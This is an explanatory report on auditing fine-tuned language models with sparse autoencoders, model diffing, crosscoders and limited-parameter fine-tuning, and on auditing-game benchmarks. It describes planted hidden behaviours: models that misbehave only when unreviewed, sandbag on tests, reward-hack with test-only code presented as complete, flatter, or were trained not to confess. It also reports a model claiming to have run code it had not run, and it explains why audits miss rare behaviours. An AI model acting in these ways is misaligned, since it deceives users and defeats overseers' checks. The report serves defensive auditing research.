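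The same study has evidence that individual latents keep their function in the chat model. Farrell and colleagues used a Gemma Scope autoencoder to find latents that are active on text about dangerous biology. Whenever one of these latents was active in the chat model, they set it to a large negative value. The model then got many biology questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Pushing the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents had a much weaker effect. The dictionary's directions therefore still had a specific effect in a model the autoencoder had not trained on, although the intervention also damaged answers on other subjects.

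### Narrower fine-tunes

Chat training is broad, and companies do it with great care, so a small developer's fine-tune is more likely to resemble the two that Kutsyk and colleagues tested in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024). These were MetaMath, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, fine-tuned further on Python code. Both fine-tunes changed every layer. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the pretrained models, at layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma.

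| | Mistral-7B | Maths fine-tune | Gemma 2B | Python fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 53.6 | 84.7 |
| FVU | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 11.27 |
| Delta loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Latents never active | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

For the maths fine-tune, the FVU rose by almost a third while delta loss barely changed, so an auditor who checked only delta loss would have missed the change. For the Python fine-tune, the autoencoder's error was eleven times that of guessing the average. Nearly half of its latents had never been active on the original Gemma, but almost all of those were active on the fine-tuned model. A latent that was never active during labelling can't have a meaningful label, so it is a warning sign if many of these latents appear in a reading.

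Kutsyk and colleagues also tested whether each latent was active on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. They sampled 1,000 latents and correlated each one's activations in the two models. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents had correlations above 0.8, but the researchers suspect this could be noise.

Comparing the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text is a way to predict whether a released autoencoder will still fit. It takes little compute and doesn't require the autoencoder. The average cosine similarity between the two models' activations at each token was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. If the two activations have the same length, the squared size of the shift between them, as a share of the activation's squared length, is 2 × (1 − similarity), or about 7% for Mistral and 66%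 for Gemma. Two models are too few to establish how low the similarity can fall before the autoencoder stops fitting.

A serious limitation is that Kutsyk and colleagues tested the autoencoders on the text they were trained on, where the fine-tuning probably mattered least, rather than on mathematics or Python. Gemma had also been through two rounds of further training, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that the first round broke the fit, so the failure may have little to do with Python.

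None of these tests covers LoRA, which many small developers use. LoRA's low rank doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will still fit. A rank-16 LoRA changes each adapted matrix's output in at most 16 directions, but if a developer adapts both matrices that write to the residual stream in each of 32 layers, the changes can span 1,024 directions by the last layer. The frozen weights in later layers also produce different outputs because their input has changed. A LoRA fine-tune may well shift activations less than full fine-tuning does, but a developer still has to measure the shift.

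These tests also don't cover models trained to reason at length before answering. He et al. trained their autoencoders on passages of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on texts of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of those texts, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Length alone is therefore a small problem at that scale, though a reasoning model's activations may also differ for other reasons.

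### Compressed models

Developers sometimes prune a model before deploying it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also takes into account how strong each weight's input usually is. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google DeepMind's released autoencoders to models with half their weights set to zero.

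| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers who prune with Wanda can keep using existing autoencoders, at least at moderate pruning levels. The perplexity results for Gemma 3 1B undermine this conclusion. The Wanda-pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020, so it can hardly predict text. After magnitude pruning, perplexity is above a million, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 262,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Yet the autoencoder still rebuilds more than 92% of the variation in this model's activations.

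A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.011 with only 11 active latents is so low that a few very large components probably account for most of the variation in the activations. If pruning leaves those components intact, the FVU stays low whatever happens to the rest, so a low FVU is poor evidence that the autoencoder captures what the model is doing. Gemma 2 2B is a fairer test because Wanda pruning only about doubled its perplexity. FVU on that model rose by 40%, though its perplexity was oddly high even before pruning.

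Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the original and pruned models and looked for latents with matching directions. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the most rarely active latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequently active ones. These comparisons used a single seed, apparently the same one for both models. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting values, fewer than 4% of the latents matched. Rarely active latents get few updates in training, so some of them may match only because they have stayed close to a shared starting point. If they do survive pruning, that would help auditors, who often look for rare concepts.

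In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda, a pruning method, to remove half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared existing autoencoders with new ones trained on the pruned models. At Gemma's layer 12 attention output, the existing autoencoder scored 0.852 for preserving the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, and the new one scored 0.824. The two performed comparably across all the sites tested, so there was little reason to train a new one. The study is about pruning, but a small developer is perhaps more likely to use quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

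### A new concept without a latent

These measures are all averages over many tokens, so a behaviour that appears rarely has almost no effect on them. Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned to steer users towards one supplier, and represents this with a direction that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks. On an ordinary token, the activation's squared distance from the average is 100 and the autoencoder's squared error is 20, so the FVU is 20%. On one token in 10,000, the new concept adds a vector of length 5, whose squared length is 25, and the autoencoder misses all of it.

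On a token with the new concept, the error is 20 + 25 = 45 and the variation is 100 + 25 = 125, which gives an FVU of 36%. Averaged over all tokens, the error is 20 + 25/10,000 = 20.0025 and the variation is 100.0025, so the overall FVU is 20.002%.

A developer could not detect that change. If the error varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over 100,000 tokens is uncertain by about 0.03 points, which is about 15 times the size of the change. The concept would have to be present on about 5% of tokens to raise the FVU by one point. Delta loss is no more sensitive. If the missing concept raised the prediction error by 3 on each affected token, the average would rise by 0.0003, whereas the maths fine-tune of Mistral moved it by 0.01 without obvious harm.

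Sorting tokens by error helps only a little. Of the 100,000 tokens, ten have the new concept, and about five of those have an error above 45. If errors are normally distributed, about 600 ordinary tokens also exceed 45. An auditor could have a language model read all of these tokens and, with some luck, might notice that several concern the same supplier.

How well a released autoencoder fits a fine-tuned model depends on how fine-tuning creates new behaviour. The model may only have learned to combine concepts it already had, such as suppliers, recommendations and persuasion. The autoencoder's existing latents would then be active, and an auditor might find it odd that a persuasion latent appears in answers about printer paper. If fine-tuning instead creates a new direction, the autoencoder has no latent for it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder,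 Dumas and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier researchers had reported concepts in chat models with no direction in the pretrained model, though some of these reports may be artefacts of how crosscoders are trained.

The new direction might also partly overlap with an old one. If its cosine similarity with a latent for enthusiastic language is 0.6, it adds 5 × 0.6 = 3 to that latent's score, perhaps enough to activate it. The auditor would then see the label "enthusiastic language" and stop investigating.

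### Refitting the autoencoder

A released autoencoder that fits a fine-tuned model badly is still a good starting point for further training. McDougall and colleagues made Gemma Scope 2's chat autoencoders by further training the ones for the pretrained models. They report that this was faster than training from scratch and kept the number of active latents more stable. They also cite earlier DeepMind work in which adapting autoencoders to a chat model rarely replaced many latents and left the latents as interpretable as before.

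Kissane and colleagues refitted their pretrained Mistral autoencoder by continuing to train it on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the one they had trained from scratch. The refitted autoencoder was about as accurate and used fewer latents per token, even with the unusually long activations included. This was their first attempt, and they had not tuned the settings. They ran the chat model on general text, not conversations, and did not test whether the refitted latents were still interpretable.

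A small developer could afford to refit the autoencoders. The estimate below covers refitting the residual-stream autoencoders with 262,144 latents at the four layers Google recommends, using 5 million tokens of the fine-tuned model's replies. It assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at a sixth of its peak speed, and that the 4B model generates 1,000 tokens a second and the 27B model 500.

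| Step | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the replies | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Collecting the activations | 4 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Training four autoencoders | 16 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Total cost | About $5 | About $11 |

Even with 100 million tokens, the GPU time would cost only about $100 to $230. Keeping the 27B model loaded while training one of its autoencoders would take about 99 GB of memory, more than an 80 GB H100 has, but a developer can save the activations first and then unload the model. The activations for 5 million tokens take up about 54 GB per layer, so storage isn't the obstacle it is for a full suite of autoencoders. The engineer's time will probably cost much more than the GPU, especially if nobody on the team has trained an autoencoder before.

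If no autoencoder suite exists for a model of the right size, a developer may be able to start from a smaller model's autoencoder. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred autoencoders between models using a linear map between their residual streams. Starting from a transferred autoencoder reduced the compute needed to train one for the larger model by up to about 50%.

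Refitting the autoencoder changes its latents, so their labels may no longer apply. The developer can compare each latent's direction before and after refitting, keep the labels of those whose direction hardly changed, and relabel the others if they turn up in an audit.

Refitting the autoencoder improves its average fit but may still not produce a latent for a rare behaviour. If the supplier concept appears on one token in 10,000, then 5 million tokens contain 500 examples, spread over many supplier names and kinds of question. The active latents are already used for other concepts, and a latent that never activates gets little or no training unless the software resets it.

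The developer can include the fine-tuning data in the refit. If something in that data taught the model to favour a supplier, relevant examples are probably far more common there than in general conversation. A set of 6,000 transcripts with 1,000 tokens each is about the size of the dataset Kissane and colleagues used for their refit. Adding it costs little and gives the new concept a better chance of getting a latent, although none of the studies above tested this.

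### Changing the model instead

A developer can also keep the autoencoder unchanged and adapt the model to it by inserting the autoencoder at its layer and training a small LoRA until the model predicts text well from the rebuilt activations. This would lower delta loss and make the autoencoder appear to fit better.

The audit would then examine a different model from the one that customers use. The extra training might weaken the behaviour the auditor is looking for, or move it into directions that the autoencoder misses. If the developer deploys the adapted model instead, that model needs its own behavioural tests. Refitting the autoencoder avoids this problem because it does not change the model being audited.

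### Checking the fit

A developer who can load the model and the autoencoder in SAELens can check most of this in an afternoon, without help from an interpretability specialist.

1. Run the autoencoder on the exact model it was trained on, and calculate FVU, L0 and delta loss. If the FVU is far worse than the published value, the likely cause is a wrong layer, site or scaling. Fix that before going further.

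2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 100,000 tokens or more. Use general text for one sample and the product's own conversations, in the normal chat format, for another. McDougall and colleagues used about 2 million tokens for their published measurements. Leave out the markers that start and end texts, and report unusually long activations separately.

3. Compare the scores for the two models, sample by sample. An FVU that rises from 0.32 to 0.42, as in the maths fine-tune of Mistral, is probably tolerable. If it is close to 1 or higher, don't use the readings. A large change in L0, or many latents that were never active before, also calls for a refit. Check separately that the fine-tuned model still predicts text well without the autoencoder, since the FVU can be low on a broken model.

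4. Choose a few latents that matter to the audit, such as those for flattery or deception. Write about 20 passages that should activate each one and 20 that shouldn't, and run them through the fine-tuned model. A latent that fails here is no use in the audit, however good the averages are.

5. Look for something that the fine-tuning certainly taught. If the developer trained the model to recommend their own warranty, some latent should be active when it does so and inactive in similar answers without the recommendation. If there is none, the dictionary has probably missed a change that the developer made on purpose and knows how to trigger, and it is unlikely to do better with an accidental one.

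## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

A developer who fine-tunes an open model still has the base model. Here "base model" means the version the developer started from, which may itself be a chat model. An auditor with both versions can look for what the fine-tuning changed instead of searching through everything the model does.

### Subtracting the activations

The cheapest comparison doesn't need an autoencoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on the same 10,000 pieces of text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They read the middle layer at the first five tokens of each text and subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's. For token position j, the result is

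δ_j = average over all texts of (h_j fine-tuned − h_j base)

Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out in the average, while a shift that is present on every text remains.

The researchers read each δ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, directly to δ and lists the top words. Patchscope inserts δ into a short prompt that repeats each word after an arrow, so the model continues the pattern by naming whatever δ resembles. Steering adds δ, multiplied by the largest factor that keeps the answers coherent, to every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests.

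One of the study's test models was a Qwen 2.5 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on lists of numbers, which had somehow given it a preference for cats. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee". A developer would probably not have guessed the preference for cats from reading the number lists.

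A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour. The study covered 33 of them, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An investigator agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had been trained on. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the rough topic.

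| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method also worked when comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, even though that difference includes all of the chat training. Most of the model organisms were LoRA fine-tunes, and full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces.

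A developer who fine-tuned a model on cake recipes already knows what it was trained on, so these results are less useful to developers than they look. The method helps more with a model that somebody else fine-tuned, or with a side effect that the developer did not expect, such as the love of cats.

The method is also weak at detecting rare behaviour. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned model represents a favoured supplier with a vector of length 5 on one token in 10,000, which adds only 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 to the average difference. If the two models also differ by a random vector of length 10 on each text, these random vectors average to a length of about 10 / √10,000 = 0.1, which is 200 times as long. The method can find the supplier only if fine-tuning has also left some trace of it on text unrelated to suppliers.

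### Counting how often each latent is active

A released autoencoder can show the effect of fine-tuning in terms of labelled concepts. The developer runs both models on the same few million tokens, measures the share of tokens on which each latent is active, and sorts the latents by how much that share has changed. If a latent for praise is active on 0.2% of tokens in the base model and 0.6% in the fine-tuned one, the developer has a reason to test the fine-tuned model for flattery.

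The autoencoder has to fit both models, or the counts may change without any change in meaning. If both models read identical text, any difference in the counts comes from inside the models. If each model writes its own replies, the counts also reflect changes in behaviour, but they are noisier.

With so many latents, chance alone will make some appear to have changed. If a latent is active about 100 times per million tokens in both models, and the two counts are independent, they will differ by 50 or more in roughly one comparison in 2,500. A dictionary of 262,144 such latents would therefore produce about a hundred false alarms. Latents also tend to be active several times in the same document, which makes chance differences larger. A developer should repeat the count on fresh text and keep only the latents that change both times.

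A developer who is already refitting an autoencoder can also track how each latent changes along the way, a variant called stage-wise model diffing.

Some evidence about autoencoders in this role is discouraging. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried them and several other tools on small models with planted quirks. They found "little valid signal" from the autoencoders and left them out of their main results. A count also can't show a concept for which the dictionary has no latent.

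### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

A crosscoder avoids that problem because it learns its dictionary from both models at once. Each latent j has one activation f_j, calculated from both models' activations, but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, its direction for the base model should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

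Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_fine-tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_fine-tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

Equal lengths give a score of 0.5. A length of 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model gives 0.975. In their earlier paper on crosscoders, Minder and colleagues count any feature scoring above 0.9 as belonging only to the fine-tuned model. In their main experiments, they compared the fine-tuned chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the pretrained version.

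Many of these latents turned out to be false positives. Early crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two directions. This penalty can cause errors in two ways.

The first error is shrinkage, in which the penalty can reduce a weak concept's length to 0. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 0.3 in the pretrained one, the activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.7 per unit of length. With squared error, the best length s for the chat model minimises (3 − s)² + 0.7s, which gives 2.65. For the pretrained model it minimises (0.3 − s)² + 0.7s, which gives 0, because any positive length adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Δ is then exactly 1, so the concept looks new in the chat model although the pretrained model already had it.

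The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. A single latent with a direction of length 2 in each model adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the training penalty. Two separate latents, each with a direction of length 2 in its own model, add the same amount and rebuild the activations equally well, so training doesn't favor the single latent. After such a split, an auditor would see one concept disappear and another appear, even though both models have the same concept.

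To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues take a latent's contribution to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best explains the pretrained model's activations. They divide this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's errors and to its rebuilt activations distinguishes the two faults, because a shrunken concept appears in the errors and a split concept appears in the rebuilt activations.

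The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text. BatchTopK does not penalize direction lengths, and a concept split in two uses two of the limited number of latents it keeps. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 latents that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed the test. Most of the corresponding BatchTopK latents passed, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

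Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affected the model's behaviour. They added the chat model's latents to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. All the latents in the dictionary together closed 78% of the gap over those tokens but only 59% over whole replies, where the crosscoder's errors contained at least as much of the difference as its latents did. An auditor who reads every latent can therefore still miss much of what changed.

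About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An auditor who removes these markers to get rid of unusually large activations may lose some of the best evidence.

Crosscoder training also favours latents that the two models share. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that cuts the error by 0.6 in each model cuts the total by 1.2, so training favours it over a latent that cuts the error by 1.0 in one model only. A crosscoder could therefore easily fail to learn a latent for a rare new behaviour in a lightly fine-tuned model. It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different places.

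### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

The three methods so far read activations. Limited-parameter fine-tuning trains the model a little further instead and observes how quickly it picks up a suspected behaviour. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden corner needs only a small push to show it everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this procedure:

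1. Write 200 to 450 examples in which an assistant shows the suspected behaviour openly.
2. Fine-tune the model on them for about 100 steps, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Every few steps, have a language model score the answers to separate test prompts.
3. Repeat with all the parameters, and divide the first score by the second.
4. Do the same with a control, such as the base model.

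Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 60 out of 100 when the developer updates 5% of the parameters and 80 when they update all of them, a ratio of 0.75. If the base model scores 8 and 80, its ratio is 0.1, and the developer should investigate further. The share of parameters updated matters because with too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour easily.

Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one flattered users by accepting bad arguments, and another left out obvious dangers. Ten attacks that try to draw out hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, worked no better on these models than on clean controls. Limited-parameter fine-tuning at 5% separated all five from their controls, although the training examples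 did not contain the trigger.

The method also distinguished seven models in AuditBench, the suite of test models by Sheshadri and colleagues, from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on. A developer would make the same comparison. The training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour, so a developer's suspicion doesn't have to be exactly right. However, Kane and colleagues had selected the seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B.

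Two further tests used behaviour that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B sometimes expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and it needed fewer parameters to learn to do so openly than Qwen3-32B and an OLMo model did. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. With 5% of the parameters, its ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. The ratio was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search of prompts had failed to find in the model.

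The best fraction varied between behaviours and experiments, so a developer has to try several. Most of the planted behaviours separated best at 3% to 10%, but laziness needed 10% to 50%. Gemma's distress needed 15% to 25% in one experiment, while 5% was enough in another.

A bigger problem is that the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour. Each suspected behaviour needs its own set of examples, and the method won't find one that nobody thought to test. A positive result also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour. False alarms seem likely in commercial models. A model fine-tuned to recommend a shop's products may learn to promote one supplier faster than its base model does, simply because it has already been trained to make recommendations. A second control would help,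 such as a set of examples about recommending products fairly. If the earlier training explains the faster learning, the fine-tuned model should learn these examples quickly too.

### What each comparison needs

The table gives estimates for a model with 8 billion parameters, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at a sixth of its peak speed. The crosscoder has 131,072 latents at one layer and trains on 100 million tokens. The estimate for limited-parameter fine-tuning assumes 18 runs per behaviour (two models, three fractions and three random seeds) at about 18 minutes each, the average in Kane and colleagues' experiments on models of that size.

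| Method | GPU time | Data | Skill | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Seconds for the averages, longer for steering | 10,000 ordinary texts | Running published code and reading lists of words | Not needed |
| Latent counts | About 10 minutes | About 3 million tokens, general and from the product | Loading an autoencoder, checking its fit, basic statistics | A released one that fits both models |
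| Crosscoder | About 8 hours, $22 | 100 million tokens of web text and chats | Training sparse networks and checking for artefacts | The crosscoder takes its place |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | About 5 hours, $16, for each suspected behaviour | 200 to 450 examples for each behaviour | Ordinary fine-tuning, with a small change to the training code, and writing a scoring guide | Not needed |

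GPU time is unlikely to determine whether a developer can run any of these methods. An engineer who has just fine-tuned a model already has most of the skills for the first and last. The crosscoder is the hardest to run well, because a poor one still produces thousands of latents that look like real findings.

### Narrow research models and broad training sets

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained on a single subject, which probably makes the traces unusually easy to read.

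*Narrow Finetuning* attributes them to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about football. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant shift had been making those predictions worse.

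They then added unrelated web text to the 40,000 training documents. Even 4,000 extra documents weakened the traces considerably. With as many unrelated documents as relevant ones, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 extra documents reduced the traces to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

The bad-advice models are more worrying. When the researchers retrained them with unrelated chats mixed in, the traces weakened, but the harmful behaviour mostly remained. The agent still did better with the activation differences than without them.

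Broad fine-tuning left much less evidence in the readings. The researchers found no clear trace of chat training in Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 1.7B, the only sign was seven Chinese phrases at one token position. Three models that another group had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes use them to describe the training. The agent did better with the readings alone than when it could also question the models, because when questioning them it kept describing imaginary pictures and lost track of what it had found.

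Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They built 61 models from OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some models learned from example conversations or invented documents, and others through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For the most realistic version, they added the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers had originally used and repeated that whole stage of training.

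Another 96 models were made by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. An investigator then used an activation oracle on unrelated prompts to guess each model's quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk worked into the original preference data | 10.8% |
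| Distillation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Other tools showed similar drops for distilled models. Among the directly trained models, the methods ranked differently from one quirk to another and often between the two base models. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation isn't just noise, although the researchers could check this for only one quirk.

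Mixing in unrelated data had less consistent effects in Szablewski and colleagues' study than in *Narrow Finetuning*. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the oracle did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two, and about the same in four. The disagreement may come partly from the methods used to examine the models. With the logit lens, which both studies used, mixed models did tend to be somewhat harder to read, but Szablewski and colleagues had too few usable steering results to compare. They also later found that one of their sources of unrelated data contained many duplicates, so some of their mixtures were less varied than they intended.

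These models are all small and their quirks are harmless, but the results are discouraging for a company with a broad training set. Suppose it fine-tunes a support assistant on 50,000 conversations about deliveries, refunds, warranties and complaints, and 1% of them favour one supplier. The average activation difference will probably show only that the model is a polite support agent, if it shows anything. Many companies also use a larger model to write their training answers, which is a form of distillation, and distilled quirks were among the hardest to find. A comparison that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the company's model is free of quirks.

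The company can still improve the comparison by subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on its own conversations, one subject at a time, so that the supplier is present in many of the texts in at least one group. Crosscoders have found real changes after broad chat training, though a small LoRA changes a model far less. Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't depend on a trace in unrelated text, so it may be less affected by a broad training set, but Kane and colleagues didn't test that directly.

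Because narrow fine-tunes are easy to interpret, a company could also use one to check training data it doesn't quite trust. If it bought a batch of conversations from a contractor, it could fine-tune a throwaway copy of the base model on that batch alone and compare the copy with the original. Any theme common to the whole batch should stand out more than it would in the finished model. None of these studies tried this, and it would miss a problem spread thinly across every batch.

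## Whether the tools find hidden behaviour in controlled tests

A developer can't judge an auditing tool by trying it on their own model, because they don't know what there is to find. Researchers instead test tools with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to misbehave in a specific way and investigators who don't know the behaviour try to identify it. A tool helps if investigators succeed more often with it than without it.

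In an influential 2025 game of this kind, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators with only black-box access could not identify them.

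Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the hidden behaviour. Researchers can run automated auditors on the same game as often as they like, but until 2026 only a handful of models were available for these tests.

### Fifty-six models with a planted behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on 56 target models, four for each of 14 behaviours. All 56 are fine-tuned versions of the Llama 3.3 70B chat model. The researchers also released versions built on Qwen3-14B, but left them out of the main results.

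Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others, like secret geopolitical loyalties, appear only in particular circumstances. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that works only for the test cases and presents it as a full solution. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

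For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, half of them more effectively than the other half. Before this second round of training, the document-trained models often admitted their behaviour, but most of the conversation-trained ones did not do so reliably. Asking a fine-tuned model about its hidden behaviour is therefore a poor test, even if it has not been trained to hide anything.

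The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target in all 13 configurations and has one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model checks whether any of them is right. The agent ran 16 times on each target in each configuration, about 11,600 runs in all.

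### What helped the agent

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | The target continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The target writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The target continues a reply that somebody else has started | 51.6% |
| None | The agent only chats | 35.5% |
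| The first three tools, one prompt at a time | As above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best configurations did better than chatting with the target because they use a helper model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all on the target and returns the answers. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chatting.

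Each rate in the table comes from 896 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, but the actual error is probably larger because runs on the same model resemble one another. Differences of about a point could therefore easily be noise, while the gains of 16 to 22 points from batches are far too large to be.

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

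| How the target learned its behaviour | Training not to confess | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less effective | About one point |
| Documents | More effective | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | More effective | Down 3.8 points |

Activation oracles and one of the steering methods did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

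Much of the black-box tools' success also came from the document-trained models. Batched text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of these models. It averaged 58.0% over all four groups, which implies about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue a text. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the more effective training not to confess, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

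A support assistant that a company has fine-tuned on past conversations is more like the conversation-trained models. It is easier to audit in one respect, because nobody has trained it not to confess, but the company should not expect anything close to the 58% in the first table.

### One case where the autoencoder helped

One document-trained model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

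If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap this wide in its favour would occur about once in 130 such comparisons. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked the example from 56 models, and it came from the 12 models they had used to develop their tools. They had also chosen the autoencoder's filter setting by how well it worked on those 12. The activation oracle found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and batched prefilling and text completion each found it in 15.

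The same caution applies to the rise from 40.2% to 46.9%. Six of the 14 models in that group were development models, so tuning may explain part of the gain. Tuning can't explain all of it, because the conversation-trained group with the same confession training also contained six development models and barely gained.

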